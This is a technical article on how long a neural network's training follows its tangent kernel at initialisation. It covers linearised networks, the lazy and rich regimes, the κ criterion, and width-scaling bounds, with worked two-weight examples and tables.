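# How long a neural network follows its tangent kernel at initialisation, and why the two then diverge

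## Training a network and training its tangent kernel

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The path the weights take is usually too complicated to describe with a formula. For a short time after the start, though, a network behaves almost identically to a much simpler model, which depends only on the starting weights and the training data, and whose entire training can be described with a formula. The two then diverge. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that this agreement lasted about 140 batches in one image classifier, or half a pass through the training data.

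The simpler model is a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from the training examples, weighting each by the similarity between its input and the new one. A fixed function called the kernel measures this similarity. Here the kernel is derived from the network itself and is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

### The network, the loss and the step

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and θ is the list of all the weights. In the main experiments of Vyas and colleagues the task was to tell dogs from horses in small colour images. The network returned a single number, and training pushed that number towards +1 for one animal and −1 for the other. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For square loss it is half the sum of the squared errors:

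L = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ; θ) − yⱼ)²

Gradient descent computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. The learning rate η scales each step. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. Width is the number of units in a hidden layer. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, width is the number of channels.

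The loss of any non-trivial network is a non-convex function of the weights. It can have local minima that are not global, and a method that uses only the local slope has no general guarantee of avoiding them. Yet *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) points out that gradient descent on networks of practical size always reaches a global minimum. Much of the early interest in the tangent kernel came from the hope of explaining this.

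### How the outputs move

The trick is to stop watching the weights and watch the outputs. It is easiest under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that the weights follow a smooth curve in time t. Let ℓ′ⱼ stand for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example j (for square loss, simply the error f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights. Then:

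dθ/dt = −η Σⱼ ℓ′ⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt

df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ Θₜ(x, xⱼ) ℓ′ⱼ, where Θₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The first line is gradient flow, the second is the chain rule, and the third substitutes the first into the second. The outputs change at a rate equal to minus the current tangent kernel, Θₜ, times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Θₜ is also called the empirical NTK. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the network's output gradients at those inputs, taken with respect to the weights and evaluated at time t. When Θₜ(x, x′) is large, a step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x substantially.

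The equation is exact for differentiable networks of any size, at every moment of training. If training uses batches, the sum runs over the examples in the current batch.

The equation is also of little use as it stands. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) lists three reasons: Θₜ involves a sum over every weight, it changes as the weights change, and it is random because the starting weights are random. Computing the kernel partway through training therefore requires training the network to that point.

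### Freezing the kernel

The approximation consists of one move: replace Θₜ by Θ₀, the kernel at the starting weights θ₀, and keep it there. That is the same as replacing the network by its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

which is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights only. As a function of the image it remains as crooked as the original network, because the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on x in a complicated way. Since that gradient never changes, neither does the kernel.

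A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose f(x) = a·w·x starts at a = w = 1 and is trained on one example, x = 1 with label 4, at η = 1. The tangent kernel is (a² + w²)·x·x′, so at the training input it starts at 2. The error is 3, so the outputs of the network and its linearisation both initially rise at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6. When the network's output reaches 2.5, halfway from its initial value to the label, its kernel has grown to 5 and its output is rising at 7.5. The linearised network's output rises at only 3 when it reaches the same value. Both eventually fit the example, the network at a = w = 2 and the linearised network at a = w = 2.5.

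With a frozen kernel and square loss, the equation for the outputs becomes a linear differential equation, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, wrote out its solution. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels, and Θ₀ without arguments the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. On the training inputs,

fₜ(X) = Y + e^(−ηΘ₀t) (f₀(X) − Y),

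and on any other input x, provided the matrix Θ₀ has an inverse,

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ₀(x, X) Θ₀⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ₀t)) (f₀(X) − Y).

One can therefore compute the linearised network's prediction at any time without training it. For gradient descent with a finite step size, the exponential becomes (I − ηΘ₀)ᵏ, where k is the number of steps.

The matrix exponential acts separately along each eigenvector of Θ₀, a direction that the matrix only stretches. The component of the initial error f₀(X) − Y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt), so components with larger eigenvalues are fitted faster.

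If the kernel matrix for two training images has 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 off it, a small training step on one image at the starting weights changes the network's output on the other by almost as much. The matrix has eigenvalue 10 for errors that are equal on both images, and 0.1 for errors that are equal and opposite. The share of each error left after a given training time, measured as learning rate times number of steps, is shown below.

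| Time | Equal errors (eigenvalue 10) | Opposite errors (eigenvalue 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.46 | 1% | 96% |
| 5 | practically none | 61% |
| 46 | none | 1% |

Suppose the two images have labels 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0. By time 0.46 the outputs are about 0.52 and 0.47, so the model has learnt the average of the labels but almost none of the difference between them. Learning the difference takes a hundred times as long, or about 4,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with about 45 for the average.

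Real kernels have gaps of this kind. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading direction was almost a constant function, the same value for every digit, and the frozen kernel fits it about 42 times faster than the next. (They average the loss over the examples, where Lee and colleagues sum it. Averaging divides every rate by the number of examples, which matters to anyone comparing eigenvalues between papers.)

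### Three kernels with similar names

Much confusion in this literature comes from running together the moving kernel, the initial kernel and the infinite-width NTK.

The moving kernel Θₜ is the tangent kernel of a particular finite network during training, and it appears in the exact equation for that network's outputs. The initial kernel Θ₀ is its value at the start of training. Θ₀ depends on the random draw of the weights and governs the training of the linearised network. As the layers grow wider under suitable scaling, Θ₀ approaches the infinite-width NTK, a fixed, non-random kernel that depends on the architecture but not on any particular network's weights.

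Papers use "NTK" and "empirical NTK" differently. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), uses "NTK" for the infinite-width kernel and "empirical NTK" for a finite network's kernel. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) uses "NTK" for the finite network's kernel and "limiting kernel" for the infinite-width one. Vyas and colleagues use "empirical NTK" for a model, the linearised network without its first term f(x; θ₀), so that its output starts from zero instead of the random network's initial output.

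Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They compared the course of training with the predictions of two frozen kernels, the initial kernel Θ₀ and the infinite-width NTK, and Θ₀ predicted it better. They attribute this to the distance between the two kernels, which shrinks only like 1/√n as the width n grows, whereas the kernel's drift during training shrank roughly like 1/n in their measurements. At finite width, the random starting weights caused more prediction error than the kernel's movement did.

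The infinite-width NTK is closer to the network than the initial kernel is when the measure is how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. Vyas and colleagues fitted a power law to this fall for each model and found exponents of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the initial kernel (a larger exponent means a faster fall). Neither kernel came very close to the network. This experiment compared test error after training, whereas the previous one compared the course of a single training run. A kernel can follow that course well without matching the network's test error.

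### The 2018 theorem and its appeal

Jacot and colleagues introduced the tangent kernel and studied it in fully connected networks as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. They proved that the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at that limit during training, over any period in which the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs, integrated over time, remains bounded, as it does for square loss. The proof for training requires a smooth nonlinearity and takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time.

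A network with one hidden layer and a single number as input shows why, and Golikov and colleagues work it through. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx),

with n hidden units, a nonlinearity φ, and all the aᵢ and wᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Differentiating gives

Θₜ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ φ(wᵢx) φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx) φ′(wᵢx′) x x′ ].

This is an average over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value as n grows and is no longer random in the limit. The factor 1/√n also makes each weight's gradient small, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit. The output still changes by a finite amount because the small changes in many weights add up.

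If we leave out the 1/√n and shrink the starting values of the aᵢ to compensate, the untrained network is statistically the same, but its kernel grows in proportion to the width. Lee and colleagues showed that the result still holds in this more common setup if the learning rate is lowered to match.

Some of the 2018 paper's experiments show the limit failing at finite width. In a network of depth 4 and width 500, the kernel had visibly "inflated" after 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed. In another test, the target differed from the starting function along a single eigenvector, so a network with a fixed kernel would move to the target in a straight line. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all deviated from the line, the wider ones less. The narrower ones also tended to reach the target sooner, which the paper attributes to the same inflation, since a larger kernel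 has the effect of a larger learning rate.

The frozen kernel attracted theorists because it makes training easier to analyse. Square loss is non-convex in the weights but convex in the outputs, and with a frozen kernel, training becomes descent on that convex loss. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ₀ on the training data is some λ₀ > 0, every part of the error decays and the model fits all the examples. The argument still works if the kernel moves a little. Golikov and colleagues show that if the moving kernel's smallest eigenvalue never falls below λ₀/2, then at η = 1 the squared error is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value, so the loss is guaranteed to converge to zero even though the problem is non-convex in the weights. The frozen kernel also gives an explicit formula for the final predictor, so theorists could study how an architecture shapes what a network learns by studying a kernel,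 and they could draw on a long literature about kernels. The formula is hard to compute for large datasets because inverting the kernel matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Golikov and colleagues call this feasible up to about 10,000 examples and infeasible, without major optimisations, at 100,000.

Halverson tells his students they ought to object that, with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns, and its hidden layers go on representing the data much as they did at random weights. "This cannot be the crux of deep learning," he writes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that linearised networks miss this feature learning, and add that predictions based on them often overestimate how much data a network needs. Wide networks can train with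 a nearly constant kernel throughout, in what theorists call the lazy regime, but for other networks the frozen kernel can at best describe the start of training. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, makes the testable prediction that the network should track its linearisation during the early epochs, more closely the wider it is, and that the match should fade as the features change.

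## Why the two agree at the start and how fast they part

Any model whose outputs depend smoothly on its weights stays close to its linearisation for some time after training starts, because the two begin with the same outputs and the same kernel. Width, architecture and data affect only how long this agreement lasts.

### The first term of the gap

Collect the outputs on the training inputs in a vector f and the loss derivatives ℓ′ⱼ in a vector g. Under gradient flow the two models follow

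df/dt = −η Θₜ g(f)

df_lin/dt = −η Θ₀ g(f_lin)

At t = 0 the outputs are equal, so g is equal too, and both kernels are Θ₀. The outputs of the two models therefore start to move at the same rate. Differentiating the network's equation once more, with dots for rates of change in time, gives

d²f/dt² = −η Θ̇ₜ g − η Θₜ ġ

At t = 0 the last term is the same for both models, because ġ depends only on the curvature of the loss and on how fast the outputs are moving. The term with Θ̇ₜ is absent from the linearised network, whose kernel never changes. It accounts for the whole difference between the two second derivatives, and so

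f(t) − f_lin(t) = −½ t² η Θ̇₀ g₀ + terms of order t³ and higher.

For small t, the gap is therefore approximately −½ηt² K′(0)g(0), where η is the learning rate, K′(0) is the initial rate of change of the kernel matrix K, and g(0) is the initial loss gradient. The formula also works for a test input if K is replaced by the kernel values between that input and the training inputs.

We can check the formula on the earlier example with two weights, f = a·w·x and η = 1. The weights stay equal, so the kernel is always twice the output. The output initially rises at a rate of 6, so the kernel rises at a rate of 12. With g₀ = −3, this makes the leading term 18t². At t = 0.01, the formula and the exact solutions both give a gap of 0.0018. At t = 0.02, the true gap is 0.0071, about four times as large.

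"Smoothly" here means the output has second derivatives with respect to the weights. Many practical networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The output of such a network has a kink wherever a unit's input crosses zero, so the argument strictly applies only until some unit switches on or off for one of the examples.

### Where the second derivatives come in

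The kernel is a product of gradients, so it changes only if the gradients change, and they change only if the network has non-zero second derivatives. Let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights. The product rule and the gradient-flow equation for the weights give

Θ̇₀(x, x′) = −η Σₖ ℓ′ₖ [ ∇f(xₖ)ᵀ H(x) ∇f(x′) + ∇f(xₖ)ᵀ H(x′) ∇f(x) ].

Substituting this into the formula for the gap cancels the minus signs and brings in a second factor of ℓ′. The leading term is therefore quadratic in the initial errors, so halving all the errors cuts the term to a quarter.

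In the bracket, the term with H(x) is the curvature at the input x that the linearised network leaves out. The term with H(x′) arises because the gradients at the training examples also change, so the weights of the two models follow different paths. After one discrete step from initialisation, only the curvature at x matters, because both models take the same first step.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that applies methods from physics to neural networks, calls the product of one second derivative and two gradients the differential of the neural tangent kernel. Contracting it once with the errors gives the first change in the kernel, and contracting it twice gives the second-order change in the output. The differential vanishes at infinite width, which also explains why the kernel stays fixed there.

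The same step can be repeated. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, write the rate of change of the kernel as a third-order kernel times the errors, the rate of change of the third-order kernel as a fourth-order kernel times the errors, and so on without end. Holding the ordinary kernel constant truncates this hierarchy at the first equation. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, suggests a natural improvement, which is to let the ordinary kernel change and hold the third-order one constant.

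*Taylorized Training* (Bai, Krause and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the discarded derivatives matter in practice. It expanded image classifiers in their weights to first, second, third and fourth order, and trained each expansion on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights and with the same settings as the full network. For a four-layer convolutional network, the linearised model struggled to get past the initial phase of training. The third- and fourth-order models did much better, and throughout training the changes in their test outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the full network. Across four architectures, linearised networks ended about 30 to 40 percentage points below the full networks in test accuracy, and fourth-order models 10 to 13 points below. Theory did not guarantee that the higher-order models would do this well, because a Taylor expansion need not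 be accurate so far from its starting point.

### Close at the start, or close until the end

The expansion in time gives the order of the gap but not the time at which the agreement ends. Even for a finite model, such a series may hold only in a small neighbourhood of t = 0, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) notes of its own expansion of the loss in powers of time. Bounding the gap at a later time requires bounds on how far the weights move and how quickly the gradients change along the way.

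Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, do this for a very broad class of models. They first distinguish the general fact that the two training paths start out close from lazy training, their name for the "less expected situation" in which the paths remain close until training stops. Much of the later literature relies on this distinction.

They produce lazy training by scaling a model h by a factor α and training αh, with the loss divided by α² so that the outputs still move at a normal speed. To change the output by a given amount, the weights need to move only 1/α as far, and the gradients change less over that shorter distance. All the theorems below concern gradient flow, which gradient descent follows only when its steps are small enough. The theorems also assume some smoothness, namely that the model's gradients change at a bounded rate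 near any given point and that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate everywhere.

Theorem 2.2 covers training from time 0 to a fixed time T. It requires the initial output to be zero, which can be achieved by subtracting the initial output from the model. The loss need not be convex. Throughout this period, the weights move by at most order 1/α, the outputs of αh and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/α, and their weights differ by at most order 1/α². Because the bound on the difference in weights is tighter, the agreement carries over to inputs outside the training set.

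However, the constants can grow exponentially with T. The proof bounds the gap by (C₁/αC₂)(e^(C₂t) − 1). Once t is large, multiplying α by ten keeps this bound under a given tolerance for only a fixed extra time, ln(10)/C₂.

**Theorem 2.3** removes the exponential for square loss. It does not need a zero initial output. Let E be the size of the initial error, and consider a ball of radius r around the starting weights. Within it, let Lip(h) be the greatest rate at which the outputs of h change per unit of weight movement, and Lip(Dh) the greatest rate at which its gradients change. Time is measured by K, the number of steps of size 1/Lip(h)² that make up the training so far. Then

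(gap between the outputs) / E ≤ (K²/α) · (Lip(Dh) / Lip(h)²) · E,

provided α is at least KE/(r·Lip(h)), which keeps the weights inside the ball. The factor that multiplies K² is a worst-case form of the authors' scale criterion κ, which shrinks with width under the usual scaling.

The proof shows where the square comes from. Under square loss the network's error never grows, so the weights move at a speed of at most Lip(h)·E/α and cover a distance at most proportional to t. The kernel changes by at most 2·Lip(h)·Lip(Dh) times that distance. Multiplying this bound by the error bounds the rate at which the gap between the two outputs widens. The frozen kernel adds another term, but it cannot widen the gap because a kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Integrating a rate proportional to t gives t², the same power as in the Taylor argument, but this bound holds over a whole stretch of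 training.

To find how long the guarantee lasts at a tolerance of 1%, set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve:

K = √( 0.01 · α · Lip(h)² / (Lip(Dh) · E) ).

If Lip(h), Lip(Dh) and E all equal 1, the guarantee covers K = 0.1 iterations for an unscaled model (α = 1), one iteration for α = 100, and ten for α = 10,000. Covering 140 iterations would require an α of about two million.

These figures are worst-case bounds, not forecasts of when a network leaves its linearisation. The proof assumes the steepest gradients anywhere in the ball, an error that stays at its initial size although training reduces it, and kernel changes that always push the outputs in the worst direction. A real run does not consistently meet any of these conditions. Once the bound passes 1%, it no longer guarantees that the gap is below 1%, but the actual gap may still be tiny.

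**Theorem 2.4** covers all times at once, at the price of stronger assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex in the outputs: its curvature has to lie between two positive numbers m and M. The smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel of h on the training inputs, σ², must be positive, so the model needs at least as many weights as there are outputs to fit. With c = M/m, define

C₀ = σ³ / (32 · c^(3/2) · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · Lip(Dh)),

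where ‖Dh(w₀)‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the same kernel. If the initial output of h is no larger than C₀, and α exceeds the size of the target divided by C₀, the error decays at least as fast as √c · e^(−mσ²t/4) times its initial value. If the initial output is also zero, the gap between the outputs stays of order 1/α for ever as α grows, and the gap between the weights stays of order (log α)/α².

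A bound can hold for all times because the error shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a finite distance in total and the kernel stays close to its starting value. Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for wide networks, with width in place of α. Their result also requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive.

When that eigenvalue is small, α must be large. The two training images in the earlier table gave a kernel with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. With labels 1 and 0, square loss and Lip(Dh) = 1, Theorem 2.4 requires α above 3,200 for these images. If both eigenvalues were 10, an α above 3.2 would be enough.

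### A network that can be solved exactly

A network with two weights and one training example shows how the real gap compares with these bounds. Let the output be f = uv, the target y and the loss ½(f − y)². Start at u = s and v = 0, so that the initial output is zero, and set η and α to 1. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = (y − f) v, dv/dt = (y − f) u.

Multiply the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v. The right-hand sides are then equal, so u² − v² never changes and keeps its initial value s². The tangent kernel is the sum of the squared derivatives, u² + v², and since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v²,

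Θ = √(s⁴ + 4f²).

In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve a larger version of this model, in which v is a vector of input weights. There, a large positive value of the same kind of conserved difference makes training lazy, while a value of zero makes the kernel change substantially.

In the linearised network only v moves, because the derivative of the output with respect to u is v, which starts at zero. Its kernel stays at s² and its output is y(1 − e^(−s²t)). The real network has the same kernel at first, but as v grows u starts to grow too, and each then speeds up the other. By the end of training, the output f equals y. With y = 1 and s = 1, the real network's kernel has then grown from 1 to √5, about 2.24. With y = 1 and s² = 10, it has grown from 10 to √104, about 10.2, an increase of 2%.

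The gap in this example has no t² term. The kernel depends on f², so its rate of change is proportional to f, which is zero at the start. The first term in the gap is ⅔ s²y³t³. Something similar happens in wide, smooth, fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, where Huang and Yau proved that the leading part of the third-order kernel is zero at initialisation.

The table below gives the exact solutions for three starting scales, all with target 1. Gaps are percentages of the initial error, and the last column is the longest time for which Theorem 2.3 can guarantee a gap of at most 1%.

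| s² | Kernel, start to end | Largest gap | Time when gap reaches 1% | Network's output by then | Guaranteed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 67% | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 to 2.24 | 12% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 to 10.2 | 0.2% | never | – | 0.03 |

The guarantee holds in every row but always understates how long the agreement lasts. At s² = 1 the agreement lasts about three times as long as the theorem guarantees. At s² = 10 the guarantee ends at time 0.03, when the output has covered about a quarter of the distance to the target, although the gap never exceeds 0.2%. Theorem 2.4 does not apply at s² = 10, since its condition on α becomes s² > 32 for this model.

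The first two rows also show why agreement measured in clock time can mislead. The network with s² = 0.1 stays within 1% for almost twice as long as the one with s² = 1 because it has hardly begun to learn. When its gap reaches 1%, its output has moved only 6% of the way to the target, compared with 26% for the other network. Its gap later reaches 67%.

Dividing the kernel by its initial value gives √(1 + 4(f/s²)²), which does not contain time. In this example the kernel's relative change depends only on how far the output has moved compared with the starting scale s². The ratio of the target y to s² therefore fixes the total relative change before training begins. A target of 10 with s² = 10 produces the same relative growth as a target of 1 with s² = 1. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, reach the same conclusion for a wider family of linear networks.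 When the starting weights are large compared with the target, training finishes before mutual reinforcement between the layers takes effect.

The rule is less complete for larger models. With a single training example the kernel is one number and can only grow or shrink, but a real network's kernel can also change which examples count as similar. This can happen after most of the quick progress is over. In the vector version of the model, Kunin and colleagues find that if the input weights start much larger than the output weight, the network first fits what it can with an almost constant kernel. The input weights then slowly turn towards the right direction, and the kernel changes with them. The larger the initial imbalance, the later this second phase begins.

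## Estimating the period of agreement from width, scale and depth

In the network with two weights, the ratio of the target to s² determines how much the kernel will grow. Larger networks have no such exact formula, but Chizat and colleagues derive a similar ratio, κ, from quantities computable at the starting weights. When κ is small enough, the loss falls a long way before the gradients change much, and the network is in the lazy regime. In the opposite regime, called the rich or feature-learning regime, the kernel adapts to the data as the network learns.

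### The criterion κ

Take one small gradient step of size η from the starting weights w₀. As before, h is the model, Dh its gradients with respect to the weights and D²h its second derivatives. Let y be the labels and E = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ the initial error. To a good approximation, the step lowers the loss L by the fraction

η ‖∇L‖² / L,

and it changes the gradients by at most the fraction

η ‖∇L‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖.

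Dividing the change in the gradients by the fall in the loss cancels the step size. For square loss L = ½E², and the chain rule gives ‖∇L‖ ≈ ‖Dh‖ · E, so the ratio is at most half of

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

With κ = 0.01, a step that lowers the loss by 10% changes the gradients by at most about 0.05%.

The example f = uv starts at u = s and v = 0. There the initial error is y, the second derivatives have norm 1 and the squared gradient is s², so κ = y/s². The three starting scales tabulated earlier (s² = 10, 1 and 0.1) have κ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and their largest gaps were 0.2%, 12% and 67% of the initial error.

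κ can mislead in both directions. The approximation ‖∇L‖ ≈ ‖Dh‖ · E is good only if the error lies mostly along the kernel's leading eigenvector. For the two training images whose kernel has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, an error that is equal and opposite on the two images produces a gradient ten times smaller than the approximation assumes. The bound on the change in the gradients, per unit of progress on the loss, is then ten times larger than κ suggests. κ therefore describes the fast, early part of training better than the slow part that follows. On the other hand, a small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, as Chizat and colleagues point out, and a network with a large κ may still stay close to its linearisation.

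κ is also not a time. Their bound for square loss lets the gap grow at most like κ times the square of the number of steps, so the number of steps with a guaranteed accuracy grows like 1/√κ. Cutting κ to a quarter doubles it.

### Output scale and starting weights

Multiplying the output by α changes the criterion to

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If the initial output is zero, κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Otherwise, a large α makes the initial output dominate the error, and κ levels off at ‖h(w₀)‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖². Cancelling the initial output first removes this limit, so raising α can keep pushing the network towards the lazy regime.

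Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so doubling the starting weights of a five-layer network is equivalent to setting α = 32, again provided that the initial output stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues simulated this by training a two-layer ReLU network on labels generated by a network with three hidden units. With small starting weights, the units turned towards the three directions that determined the labels, whereas with large ones the network fitted the training data while its weights hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the test error of the linearised model.

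### Width and parameterisation

The effect of width depends on how the output is scaled. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units,

h = c(n) Σᵢ φ(θᵢ),

where θᵢ holds the weights of unit i and c(n) is a factor that we are free to choose. The squared norm of the gradients adds up n contributions and is of order c²n. The units share no weights, so the matrix of second derivatives splits into one block per unit, and its norm is only of order c. The initial error consists of the labels, of order 1, and the random initial output, of order c√n. Putting these together gives

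κ of order (1 + c√n) · c / (c²n) = 1/(cn) + 1/√n.

Chizat and colleagues prove this as an upper bound on the average κ for smooth φ, when each unit's average initial output is zero.

With c = 1/√n, the scaling of the 2018 theorem, both terms are 1/√n. A network a hundred times wider has a κ about ten times smaller, and in the infinite-width limit its training is lazy. With c = 1/n, the mean-field scaling, the bound stays of order 1 at every width. Each unit's gradient is then of order 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n for the output to change at a normal speed. Each unit's weights therefore move by an amount of order 1 at any width, and the kernel changes with them. In the infinite-width limit, a partial differential equation for the distribution of the units' weights describes the training.

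A real network's parameterisation determines which of these behaviours it approaches as it gets wider. The parameterisation is the rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. The 2018 theorem uses the NTK parameterisation, which includes factors of 1/√n. The more common standard parameterisation omits them. Under either, widening the network lengthens the period of agreement if the learning rates are adjusted to match.

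The maximal-update parameterisation (Yang and Hu, 2021) keeps the hidden features changing during training at every width. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) points out that it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling for one hidden layer. Widening such a network does not move it towards the lazy regime, so width alone is a poor guide to how long the kernel will describe a training run. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, states that the relationship between starting scale, learning rate and width determines whether an infinitely wide network is lazy or rich.

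### How quickly the kernel's drift shrinks

Under the NTK parameterisation, Lee and colleagues proved that a wide network of width n stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearisation, provided the learning rate is below a threshold. The kernel drift they measured shrinks faster with width, as 1/n. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, at several widths, on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ steps of gradient descent. From width 100 to width 10,000, a drift of order 1/n shrinks a hundredfold, whereas the theorem's bound shrinks only tenfold.

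The weights changed by a fraction of order 1/√n in the first and last layers and 1/n in the middle layers. A middle layer connects two hidden layers and has n² weights, while the first and last layers each have a fixed multiple of n, so the same total movement is a smaller relative change in a middle layer.

In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) offer an explanation for the 1/*n*. They consider products of the output and its derivatives, averaged over the random starting weights. To bound the order of such an average, they link two factors whenever the average sums over a derivative index that both share, and count the linked groups. If *m* factors form *a* groups with an even number of factors and *b* groups with an odd number, the average is at most of order *n*^(*a* + *b*/2 − *m*/2).

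The kernel is a product of two linked gradients, so a = 1, b = 0 and m = 2, which gives n⁰. Its initial rate of change contains a group of three (a second derivative linked to two gradients) and an output on its own, so a = 0, b = 2 and m = 4, which gives 1/n. Higher time derivatives of the kernel are no larger, so its average change by any fixed time is of order 1/n under both gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent.

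The counting rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for deep networks without nonlinearities, for one hidden layer with a smooth nonlinearity, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are the same. They also tested it on networks with three hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 8,192 with 1,000 random starts each. The rule gives an exponent of −1 for the average that sets the kernel's initial rate of change, and they measured −0.98 for linear units, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. Gur-Ari (2020) noted in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations* that there was still no complete theoretical understanding of more general networks.

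The same paper by Dyer and Gur-Ari contains a more practical result, a formula for the leading correction to the frozen kernel:

Θ₁(t) = −∫₀ᵗ Σ O₃ e(t′) dt′ + ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀^t′ Σ O₄ e(t″) e(t′) dt″ dt′.

O₃ and O₄ are the third- and fourth-order kernels at the starting weights, e is the error that the frozen kernel predicts on the training examples, and the sums run over those examples. We can compute everything on the right-hand side before training. In the example f = uv, O₃ is zero at the start and O₄ is 4s², so the kernel is predicted to grow by 2y²/s² by the end of training, or 2κ² as a fraction of its initial value. We can compare this with the exact solution for y = 1.

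| s² | κ | Predicted kernel growth | Exact kernel growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 200% | 124% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20,000% | 1,902% |

The correction is accurate at κ = 0.1 and useless at κ = 10. A large predicted drift is therefore a good sign that the frozen kernel is a poor approximation, but it doesn't reliably estimate the actual drift.

### How long the wide-network approximations hold

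Dyer and Gur-Ari's argument holds time fixed as the width grows. It relies on a conjecture and on the assumption that a Taylor series in time can be summed. Huang and Yau prove a bound without either. For smooth nonlinearities, fixed depth and gradient flow, they show that the kernel changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/n, up to logarithmic factors, which integrates to a total change of at most order (t + t²/2)/n.

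Their bounds also show how the guaranteed period of agreement grows with width. Cutting off their hierarchy of kernels at the first equation gives the linearised network, and the typical gap per training example then grows no faster than t³/n. The linearised network is therefore guaranteed to stay within a given error for a time of order n^(1/3), so an eightfold increase in width doubles the period. Letting the second- and third-order kernels change while holding the fourth-order one constant extends the period to order n^(2/5). The exponent approaches ½ as more levels are kept.

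A separate condition limits the time to order √(λn/N), where N is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel on them. The guaranteed time is therefore shorter with more data or a smaller eigenvalue. Huang and Yau do not specify the constants, so their results show how the time scales but not how many training steps it covers. They also show that a width of order (N/λ)³, up to logarithms, is enough for the training loss to fall to zero exponentially. Practical networks are far narrower than this, usually with a width smaller than the number of training examples.

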